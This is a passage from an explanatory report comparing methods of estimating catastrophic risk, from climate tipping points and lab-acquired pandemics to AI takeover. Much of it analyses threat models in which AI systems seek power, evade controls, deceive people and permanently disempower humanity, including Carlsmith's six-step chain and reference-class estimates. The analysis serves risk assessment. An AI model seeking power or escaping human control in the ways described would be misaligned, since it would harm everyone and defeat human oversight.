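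Tipping points are another reason to look beyond the central projections. These are thresholds at which part of the climate system changes abruptly and often irreversibly. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) counts more than 20 systems that may have one, including the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest, and reports that warm-water coral reefs have already passed theirs. It warns that warming above 3°C could bring conditions unseen for millions of years, which is longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. But many of these changes would be slow. The Greenland ice sheet could take centuries or millennia to disappear, giving people time to move, though not to save their coastal cities.

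### Judgements of extinction risk

In 2020, Toby Ord put the chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000. He knew of no convincing route from warming to extinction, and his estimate, which did not come from a climate model, mostly reflected the possibility that scientists had missed something.

In 2024, Ord concluded that the risk had fallen because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range that scientists had considered and the IPCC had narrowed its estimate of climate sensitivity. Lower emissions make the future safer, whereas the new sensitivity estimate only showed that extreme warming had always been less likely than scientists had thought. However, the IPCC now expects several kinds of serious damage to begin at lower temperatures than it did in 2014.

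John Halstead's 2022 book-length report on climate change and humanity's long-term future gave much lower estimates. Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000. Halstead's best guess for the risk from indirect routes, such as a war between great powers that warming had made more likely, was also around 1 in 100,000, and Halstead found it hard to get that estimate above 1 in 1,000.

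Halstead's reasoning is easier to check than Ord's because the models' assumptions are explicit, but someone still had to choose the inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that an existential catastrophe requires extreme warming, then a global collapse, then a failure to recover. If the probabilities of these steps are 5%, 20% and 10%, the overall risk is 1 in 1,000, but if they are 1%, 10% and 1%, it is 1 in 100,000. Climate science can help estimate the first probability, but there are no data on the other two, and reasonable people could defend either set of numbers.

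The hundredfold disagreement matters less if the ranking counts only deaths by 2100 than if it also counts future generations. If warming went on causing 369,900 heat deaths a year, it would kill about 27 million people by 2100. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today adds 8 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance adds 80,000. On either judgement, most of the expected deaths come from harm that is already happening. A 5% chance of a famine that killed 800 million people would add 40 million expected deaths, more than the total from heat, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability. If the ranking also counts future generations, the choice between Ord's judgement and Halstead's can change the expected harm from climate change by a factor of up to a hundred.

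## Finding historical analogues for AI takeover

No AI system has taken control of human affairs, so an analyst who wants to count past cases has to use cases of something similar. People who worry about AI often mention gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans decide. Others mention the many inventions that could have frightened people at the time but did not end the world.

An analyst can turn either comparison into a probability in four steps. They choose a class of past cases, count how often the outcome of interest followed, state how AI differs from those cases, and decide how much weight the class deserves beside other classes. The last step is a weighted average:

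estimate = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Here p is the rate in each class, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applied this method to "superhuman AGI", meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas. The study won a $37,500 second prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

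The study estimates the chance that such AI would cause human extinction, and the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control. Neither is quite the same as AI takeover, since a takeover could leave everyone alive, and an AI system might control a factory but run it exactly as its owners wish.

### Six classes and their figures

Freitas-Groff used six classes, five of which gave a figure for extinction. The table shows the 50-year estimates.

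| Class | What the study counted | Average chance of extinction | Lowest and highest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Animals that died out after humans or introduced mammals arrived | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Feared inventions | Past inventions that might have seemed able to end humanity | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Product defects | Recalls of cars and meat, safety problems with drugs | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 58.5% |
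| Existing AI | Recorded incidents, extended to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and others | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| States and companies | Shares of spending, jobs and assets | No estimate | No estimate |

The argument for the species class is that most worries about superhuman AI are about intelligence. If highly capable agents tend to take resources from others, animals should have suffered when humans appeared, and they did. About half of megafauna species (the largest land animals) went extinct after humans arrived, as did 67% of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species).

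But humans may be a special case. Freitas-Groff knew of no other ape that had caused extinctions, so treating humans as one of eight great ape species cuts the 50% to 6.25%. Treating them as one of about 450 primate species cuts it to 0.11%. The figures were also low for mammals that people have brought to islands. Each introduced predator species raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced herbivores did not raise it.

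Humans took thousands of years to cause these extinctions, but Freitas-Groff needed a figure for 50 years. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to the possibility that AI would act no faster than humans did, in which case the human-based figures fall to zero, and the other half to the possibility that the amount of computation matters more than the number of years. On that second view, AI had about a 25% chance of doing as much computation in its first ten years as all humans had done up to the megafauna extinctions, and Freitas-Groff treated it as certain to reach that amount within 50 years.

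One possible reference class is known extinction threats. People have argued that humanity could end in many ways, and researchers have used data to estimate the probability of some of them. The highest estimate is 0.056% over 50 years, for bioterrorism. Freitas-Groff thought this class probably gave too low a figure for AI, because killing everyone by accident is very hard, but an AI system might pursue a goal that led to everyone's death.

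Some of the other comparisons are strained, as the study acknowledges. More than half of car models are recalled for some defect within 50 years, but a car defect is far less serious than human extinction. For existing AI, Freitas-Groff fitted several curves to the number of people killed in recorded incidents and extended them to 8 billion deaths. Bell curves gave a probability of zero and a power law gave up to 1 in 10,000 a year, but none of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test.

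States and companies are one class of analogue for AI because they combine many minds and can do things that no individual could. US government spending at all levels equals about 44% of the country's output, and by one measure companies hold more than half of the world's assets. These figures measure only control, and it is hard to separate what an organisation controls from what its members control, though this would be less of a problem with AI.

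### From six classes to one range

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class, the second most to known extinction threats, and much less to the rest. The weighted average was 3.75%. Weighting the table's five averages equally would give 2.6%, so the choice of weights made only a modest difference.

The type of average made a far larger difference. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, while a geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so very small estimates pull the geometric mean down much further. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. Freitas-Groff's overall figures were roughly 4% with the arithmetic mean and 0.03% with the geometric mean, which the study calculated from odds after replacing any zeros.

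If the weights express how likely each class is to give the right rate, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.001% should act as though it is about 5%. The 4% is therefore the better of the two figures for calculating expected harm, provided the analyst accepts the classes.

Across different ways of reading and combining the classes, Freitas-Groff put the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. In a world of 8 billion people, that is between 800,000 and 1.3 billion expected deaths.

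The 50-year figures cover the first 50 years after superhuman AI arrives, so they give the risk by 2070 only if it arrives almost immediately. If it arrived in 2045, only half of those years would fall before 2070. An analyst forecasting the risk by a fixed date also has to estimate when, or whether, such AI will arrive.

The estimates for control of resources were much higher, at 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% and 26%. No invention has caused human extinction, but several have transformed how people live, and both humans and their organisations have acquired enormous shares of the world's resources. Freitas-Groff expected the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control, to fall between the figures for extinction and those for resources.

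A reader of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested another class, the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. They competed with our ancestors more directly than mammoths did, much as AI systems might compete with us. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about 18 species, the Neanderthals, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, a rate of about 6%. The study left this class out because even the cause of the Neanderthals' extinction is disputed, and some of the other species disappeared partly by interbreeding.

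Freitas-Groff also said that the study's figures were meant as priors to be adjusted in light of other arguments, and that they were lower than the author's own final beliefs.

### One class worked by hand

Suppose the class of feared inventions contains n past inventions that might reasonably have seemed capable of ending humanity, and that none did. Turning this into a probability requires a prior, as it did for the years without nuclear war.

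Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, which belongs to a family called Beta distributions. A Beta(a, b) distribution gives each possible probability p a weight proportional to:

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Its average is a/(a + b). By Bayes' rule, each invention that causes extinction multiplies the weight by p, which adds 1 to a. Each invention that does not multiplies the weight by 1 − p, which adds 1 to b. After k extinctions among n inventions, the average is:

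(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The Jeffreys prior has a = b = 0.5, and k is zero because humanity is still here. The chance that the next feared invention causes extinction therefore has the same formula as the chance of nuclear use:

0.5 / (n + 1)

With nine inventions this is 5%, and with 81 it is 0.6%.

Both results match figures in the study. Freitas-Groff started with a list of historic inventions and picked out those with an imaginable route to catastrophe. Grouping similar inventions gave the 5% figure, which implies about nine groups. Counting them individually gave 0.6%, which implies about 81 inventions. Grouping therefore makes the risk estimate eight times as high, even though the history is the same.

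As with nuclear use, the estimate depends on the prior. A Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior, which starts at 1%, would give 0.1% after nine harmless groups. Freitas-Groff suggested treating the Jeffreys result as an upper limit, because it starts from even odds of extinction and ignores everything else we know, including how long humanity has survived.

The calculation also assumes that we already know how each invention turned out. It counts nuclear weapons as an invention that did not end humanity, but they still exist and could yet do so. And it treats every invention as equally informative about AI, although some resemble AI much more than others.

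### Asking which traits AI shares with past disasters

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt asked what the causes of past catastrophes had in common and whether AI has those traits, rather than looking for a class that AI belongs to.

Some causes of mass deaths and animal extinctions were natural events that were very large from the start, such as changes in climate. The others began small but could spread, either because they copied themselves, as diseases and invasive species do, or because they coordinated, as armies and hunters do. This makes sense, since anything that does worldwide damage has to start at that scale or have some way of reaching it.

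An AI system can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data. Developers may also be able to train AI systems to coordinate in far larger groups than the roughly 150 people that Steinhardt thinks human evolution prepared us for. These AI systems might seek power as groups of people do. Job losses caused by AI could also lead to political unrest.

Steinhardt also looked at why most predators and diseases do not wipe out their victims. Prey evolve defences, and a predator that eats nearly all its prey usually starves before it can eat the rest. A disease that kills too many hosts runs out of new ones to infect. Extinction becomes more likely when the victim has had no time to adapt and the attacker can live without it. Humans met both conditions when they reached new continents, because the animals there had never faced such hunters and people could eat other things. By the same reasoning, AI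 systems would have a strong reason to keep people alive if they still needed them to run power stations and make computer chips.

AI also has reassuring traits. Earlier technologies have not caused catastrophes on this scale, and AI might reduce famine, limit climate change or make societies richer and calmer. Steinhardt gave these traits less weight because many technologies share them, whereas hardly any can copy themselves, adapt and coordinate.

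His historical rate implied a 5% chance that a disaster would kill 10% of humanity within 25 years. He expected AI to add another 10 percentage points. He chose that figure by personal judgement, because a list of shared traits shows whether to raise or lower an estimate but not by how much.

An analyst can use Bayes' rule to update a risk estimate from these traits if they know how common the traits are among harmless things as well as harmful ones. Suppose self-copying and coordination are four times as common among causes of catastrophe as among everything else that people feared. A starting estimate of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, would then rise to odds of 4 to 19, or about 17%. Steinhardt's study does not provide that ratio. Most viruses never cause a pandemic and most organised groups never start a war, so an analyst who doesn't count those cases can easily overestimate how strongly the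 traits indicate danger.

### Why the choice of class is a problem

Suppose that 20% of new restaurants in a city close within a year. The figure is 5% for those with experienced owners and 40% for those on one unlucky street. An experienced owner now opens a restaurant on that street. If hundreds of experienced owners had already opened restaurants there, we could use their record to estimate the chance that this one will close within a year. If none had, we could not tell from the three percentages alone which rate to use.

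Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects both theories that define probability as frequency and their main rivals, including versions of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Theories that avoid it do so by saying too little about what should guide our beliefs. Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional, so closing has one probability given an experienced owner and another given the street, but no unconditional probability. He conceded that this leaves the practical problem of deciding which condition to rely on.

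An insurer with a million drivers can work around this problem by trying several ways of grouping them and keeping those that predict accidents best. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can keep the problem to a minimum when many predictions are made at once. But they say these tools cannot solve it for a single case, and AI takeover is a single case.

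### The dispute over the outside view

Forecasters take the "outside view" when they estimate from how similar cases turned out, and the "inside view" when they reason from the details of the case at hand. The outside view has a good record. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished.

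Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, accepted these results but objected to using them to dismiss arguments about AI. He argued that self-improving AI has no close precedent, whereas a student's next essay is much like many earlier ones, so experiments on homework do not show that a historical comparison will predict better than an argument about how such AI would work.

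Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the reference class that suits its view. One writer had grouped predictions of radical change from AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared the change to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggests that almost nothing would stay the same. Someone could claim after any outcome that their class was the right one.

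Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the argument and had spent much time on Yudkowsky's other points. He saw outside and inside views as ends of a scale. Outside views use simple features that have proved useful in many settings, while inside views use more abstract concepts and longer chains of inference. He thought Yudkowsky should have to show that concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had a good record of their own.

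Hanson has a point, because causal arguments about AI also depend on judging which things are similar. His reply shows that abandoning historical comparisons would not remove the need for judgement, but it does not show that any particular reference class is appropriate.

Freitas-Groff's more practical answer was to start with the classes and adjust from there, which is close to how good forecasters work, according to Philip Tetlock's research. Laying out many classes also shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. In this study, only the class based on what humans did to the megafauna gave a chance of extinction well above 50% through anything resembling displacement. Someone who thinks doom is likely therefore has to explain why AI would be more like humans arriving in Australia than like anything else on the list, or give some other kind of argument.

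### The claim that no class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the search for historical analogues more completely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that extinction from AI has no reference class because it is unlike anything that has happened. They add that how well an event fits a reference class is a matter of degree. For car accidents, they suggest that using a different set of past drivers might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify, and AI is harder still.

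Their main objection is that the usual reference classes leave out what forecasters are most unsure about. Animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents do not show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that history can offer qualitative lessons but think numerical estimates cannot justify costly restrictions to people who oppose them.

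Tetlock is more optimistic about finding analogues for unusual events. No country had left the euro, but a forecaster in 2015 could have compared a Greek exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. He defends this approach even for the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such events are far less unusual than extinction from AI. That seems right, since governments had collapsed many times before 1991.

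A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. This is a fair criticism of their policy conclusion, but it does not improve the reference classes.

Freitas-Groff's results considerably support Narayanan and Kapoor. The top of the range is about 1,700 times the bottom, compared with a 20% difference for car insurance. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in saying that the classes provide no evidence about loss of control. The species record shows that a more capable newcomer can displace others without intending to, as has happened on several continents. It does not show whether people will create such a newcomer. An analyst can reasonably estimate that separately and use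 the species record to estimate whether the newcomer would displace people.

### What makes one class better than another

Yudkowsky's barrel analogy suggests a test for the past cases. They should resemble AI about as closely as they resemble each other, and they should resemble each other closely enough that we could use some of them to predict the rest.

According to Freitas-Groff, humans wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia but only 11% to 26% in Eurasia and Africa. A prediction for the Americas and Australia based on losses in Eurasia and Africa would therefore have been far too low. This is probably because animals in Africa and Eurasia had evolved alongside humans or their ancestors and had time to develop defences, while the others met skilled hunters suddenly.

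That failure is useful because it gives people who disagree about the reference class a factual question to investigate, which is how fast AI will progress. Africa is the better comparison if AI becomes more capable gradually and people have time to adapt, and Australia is better if AI's abilities jump.

The number of independent cases matters more than the number of entries in a table. Hundreds of animal extinctions provide only a few independent cases, because a single species, humans, caused them and reached only a handful of continents.

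Researchers should also fix the rule for choosing cases before they look at the outcomes. Freitas-Groff decided in the 2020s which inventions would have seemed dangerous to people in the past. A researcher could improve on this by searching old books and newspapers for inventions that people at the time said might end the world, and including every one. The count would still depend on how the researcher grouped the inventions, but less on hindsight.

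Finally, the outcome in the class should be close to the outcome being estimated. To get from car recalls to deaths, Freitas-Groff had to assume that a recalled part with a potentially fatal defect has a one-in-a-million chance of killing its owner. Getting from deaths to extinction requires a much larger assumption, so product defects are a poor class despite their abundant data. The species class has far fewer independent cases, but they at least show what happened when a more capable agent arrived and wanted the same resources.

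## Building a probability from a chain of steps

The main alternative to historical analogues is to split an unprecedented outcome into steps that must all happen. The analyst gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies:

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the steps. The formula is a rule of probability that holds for any outcome, so errors can come only from the choice of steps and the probability assigned to each.

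A chain is most useful when some of its probabilities can be estimated from history. Beard and colleagues describe how Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, estimated the chance of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He multiplied the probabilities of four events: an initial incident, a full crisis, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and all-out war. There are historical cases of the first two, but Hellman had to rely on judgment for the last two. He openly chose evidence that kept the result low, to avoid seeming alarmist.

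### Carlsmith's six steps

For AI takeover, nearly every number in the chain is a judgement. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known chain. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
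|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
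| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure about step 3. Developers select AI systems by how they behave in training and do not directly control the systems' goals, so a system could behave well for the wrong reasons. But testing might expose most of the dangerous systems, and companies would have strong reasons not to release a system they distrusted. At step 5, Carlsmith thought a trillion dollars of damage (about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) would be a very bad sign, but he also thought governments might still respond in time. Nuclear accidents, for example, led several countries to cut back on nuclear power.

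The figure for AI takeover is the 5.4% after step 5, since step 6 is mostly a judgment about what would make the future valuable.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five steps by no more than ten percentage points, to 75%, 85%, 50%, 70% and 50%, is enough to double the product. Someone who regards steps 1 and 2 as settled, which is easier now than in 2021, gets 9.9% from Carlsmith's original figures for the other four.

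The next table keeps four of the original figures and changes only those for step 3 (the difficulty of building safe systems) and step 5 (the growth from serious damage to complete loss of power).

| | Step 5 at 10% | Step 5 at 40% | Step 5 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step 3 at 20%** | 0.6% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| **Step 3 at 40%** | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| **Step 3 at 80%** | 2.6% | 10.3% | 20.6% |

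The highest result is 32 times the lowest, and thoughtful people hold views at both extremes. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood.

Multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together exaggerates the uncertainty if the errors are independent, because some of them will cancel. Suppose each of six small probabilities has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth. Multiplying the extremes gives a range that extends a factor of 64 in either direction, but if the errors are independent, the estimated product has about a 95% chance of being within a factor of 5.5 of the truth. However, one person's errors are seldom independent. Somebody who is too pessimistic about whether developers will be careful is probably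 too pessimistic about whether governments will be.

A chain can also show where people disagree. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters for their own probabilities for each step, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports their medians as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. For the first three steps combined, the superforecasters' probability was 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, it was 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. So the dispute is mostly about what happens once unsafe systems are in use, rather than whether anyone will build them. Carlsmith read the superforecasters' reasons and changed the estimate only slightly.

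The forecasters' median probabilities for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked them directly for the probability that all six would happen, the median was 1%. The gap may mean little, because multiplying medians taken from different people can distort the total. Still, it is consistent with the common complaint that long chains make risks look too small.

### Why a product can be too low or too high

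People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never gives a single step more than 80% can give a six-step chain no more than 26%. If each step really has a 95% chance, the right answer is 74%. The error grows with the number of steps, so a sceptic can make almost any risk look small by splitting it into enough of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the "multiple stage fallacy".

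It is also hard to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. Suppose two steps each look 10% likely today, but the second would be 60% likely if the first had happened. The chance of both is 6%, but an analyst who judges both steps from today's world will get 1%. In Carlsmith's chain, a world that has reached step 4 is one where developers released dangerous systems despite strong reasons not to, which suggests that they would handle step 5 badly too.

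Ignoring dependence can also make the estimate too high. A trillion-dollar disaster would frighten people, and Carlsmith expects product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans to follow the first serious failures. An analyst who judges step 5 as though nobody would react to step 4 will overestimate its probability.

In a shorter chain, a single phrase such as "the AI systems take control" can hide half a dozen further steps that all have to succeed. Vivid stories also tend to seem likelier than they are. Carlsmith generally suspects that specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and notes that friends and colleagues who work on AI risk are not a random sample of opinion.

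As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument in three steps and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. Versions phrased in terms of humanity avoiding disaster gave the same result. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Carlsmith was already used to the six original numbers.

The phrasing could matter more to someone estimating from scratch. In Carlsmith's chain, humanity is safe if any one step fails. But safety may also require several steps: researchers must find a reliable way to control the systems, all the leading developers must use it, and governments must catch anyone who doesn't. At 80% each, the chance that all three happen is only 51%. Someone with perfectly consistent beliefs would reach the same total from either direction, but few people are that consistent, so it is worth estimating both.

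An error of a few percentage points in one step changes the final probability proportionally more when that step's probability is small. Raising a step from 95% to 99% increases the product by about 4%, but raising one from 1% to 5% multiplies it by five. Very small estimates therefore need the most careful support, whichever side of the argument they favor.

Finally, a chain covers only one route. Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound because a takeover could happen without all six steps. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Step 4 also fits poorly with a quiet takeover, in which people willingly hand over more and more authority without a trillion-dollar disaster. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for these missing routes.

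Other omissions may be larger. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* put the chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control at about 6% if AI reaches human-level generality by 2070. Adding other AI-related catastrophes brought the total to about 12%. Much of the increase comes from other dangers that AI makes worse, so in a ranking of five risks, some of it may already be included in the figures for pandemics and nuclear war.

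### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree can include several routes at once. The analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards through the failures that could produce it, joining them with two kinds of gate. An AND gate means that every failure below it has to happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities, just as in a chain. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For two independent causes:

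P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

Suppose a hacker can get into a company's network by tricking an employee, which has a 30% chance of working, or by exploiting a software flaw, which has a 20% chance. The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If the hacker must then steal an administrator's password, an AND gate joins that step to getting in.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with a single event, such as a burst pipe in a reactor, and follows the branches forward as each safety system works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both methods.

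Simple fault trees usually assume that failures are independent, which can be badly wrong. Imagine two safeguards on an AI system, each of which fails 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1% of the time. But suppose the developer is rushing to beat a competitor in a fifth of cases, and each safeguard fails 42% of the time in those cases and 2% of the time otherwise. Each still fails 10% of the time on average, but both fail 3.6% of the time.

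A Bayesian network can represent the rush to release directly. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table giving its probability under every combination of its direct causes. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities throughout the network. For example, if an inspector finds that one safeguard has failed, the chance that the developer was rushing rises from 20% to 84%, and so the chance that the other safeguard has failed rises from 10% to about 36%.

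A Bayesian network requires the analyst to supply many more numbers. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs a table of 32 probabilities. Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks above fault trees for rigour and for handling uncertainty, but warn that the modeller's starting probabilities can dominate the results when evidence is sparse. For AI takeover, a network would replace six judgements with dozens. It might still be worth building, if only to find out which judgements affect the result.

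### One model, two answers

The widest disagreement over a simple chain is the one mentioned earlier about influenza experiments. It concerns laboratory accidents rather than the natural pandemics in this ranking, but it is unusually easy to follow because both sides published every number.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied two probabilities to estimate the chance that such research would cause a pandemic. The first was the chance of an accidental infection. High-security laboratories in the United States had recorded four in the 2,044 laboratory-years covered by available records, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. The second was the chance that an infection would spread around the world, which models of influenza suggested was between 5% and 60%. Together, these gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance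 of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did this work. Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied this by the possible death tolls to get between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* on behalf of a Rotterdam laboratory that did such experiments. He kept the same two steps but also multiplied by the effect of each safety measure.

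| Fouchier's adjustment | Effect on the risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | Starts below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year | US records |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | Divides it by 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | Multiplies it by 0.35 | Studies of flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | Multiplies it by 0.2 | Studies of the drug |
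| An infected worker would give off less virus | Divides it by 100 | Assumption informed by earlier studies |
| Quarantine | Divides it by 100 | About 100 ordinary contacts, reduced to one or none |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | Divides it by 2 | Assumption |

For a laboratory with ten workers, Fouchier concluded that an infection would escape and spread less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 30 to 40 million.

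Very little of that gap comes from the accident records. Starting from zero viral infections and a laboratory with only ten workers explains a factor of about 14. The six safety factors explain the remaining factor of nearly three million, and multiplying them together is valid only if each works equally well when the others have failed.

Fouchier's factors seem unlikely to be independent. If a worker catches the virus despite vaccination and drugs, those protections have failed in that person, so it is odd to assume they would still cut the amount of virus by 99%. Drugs and quarantine also depend on somebody noticing the accident. Fouchier's factors for the two multiply to 0.002. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, the average would be 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.102, which is 51 times as high. Fouchier thought that exposures were unlikely to go unnoticed, but the chance would have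 to be well under one in a thousand for the combined factor to stay close to 0.002.

The starting rate is also open to question. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) applied the same 3/n rule that gives an upper bound on nuclear use. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper bound is 0.15% a year, close to the 0.2% they had started with. They added that laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan had reported accidental viral infections, and that laboratories commonly fail to report such accidents.

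Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an exceptionally careful one. Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed better containment, vaccination and the differences between ferrets and people as reasons their figure might be too high. A third estimate, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year for the whole United States, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Even if 20 laboratories shared the 0.002% equally, each would have more than 30,000 times the risk that Fouchier calculated.

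### What AI risk models measure

Since 2025 several groups have tried to apply reactor engineers' methods to AI. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, explain why the methods do not transfer easily. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail before anyone switches it on, but AI systems do many kinds of work in settings their developers never planned for, so nobody can list all the ways they might fail.

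Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate three quantities for a particular kind of attack: how often people attempt it, how likely every stage is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. They do this first for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then for attackers who have it. The difference in harm between the two cases is the harm due to AI.

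Small improvements at each stage compound. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, so that 3.1% of attacks work. If AI raised each stage to 60%, the share would rise to 7.8%, two and a half times as high. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, the expected harm would be five times as high.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of this kind to compare AI companies' safety thresholds. Few of the model's inputs come from measurement.

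| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Cyber harm worldwide without AI | Surveys of victims and figures for security spending: about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Ability of AI systems to carry out a long attack | Tests on a simulated company network with 32 stages |
| Number of attacks, their chance of success, the effect of restricting access to a system | Judgement by Anterola and colleagues |
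| Harm from AI-assisted biological attacks | Too little evidence for a figure |

Even the best-supported input depends heavily on how it is defined. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, a thirtieth of the worldwide estimate, because it included only losses that victims reported to it. The test results have a different weakness, since they show what a system can do on a practice network, while real companies have staff who notice intruders and fight back.

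Murray and colleagues fill the gaps by asking experts, and also experiment with using language models as estimators. They collect a range for each input, then run thousands of simulated cases to get a range for the total. This is better than a single guess, but the simulation reflects only the uncertainty that the experts included in their ranges. Murray and colleagues say that data on harm caused by AI are scarce, which makes the results hard to check.

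Dependence between steps is a weak point here too. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook it, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge neglecting correlation between the stages of an attack.

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well, but they have tested it mostly on cyber attacks. A takeover chain has no equivalent of the $500 billion baseline. Recorded incidents of AI systems evading controls or deceiving people provide data on the chain's early steps, but little evidence about whether a failure would grow into a permanent loss of human power.

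### Allowing for a mistaken model

All these calculations give the probability of a disaster if the model is right. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed adding the case in which it is wrong:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the disaster, and A is the proposition that the reasoning behind the estimate is sound.

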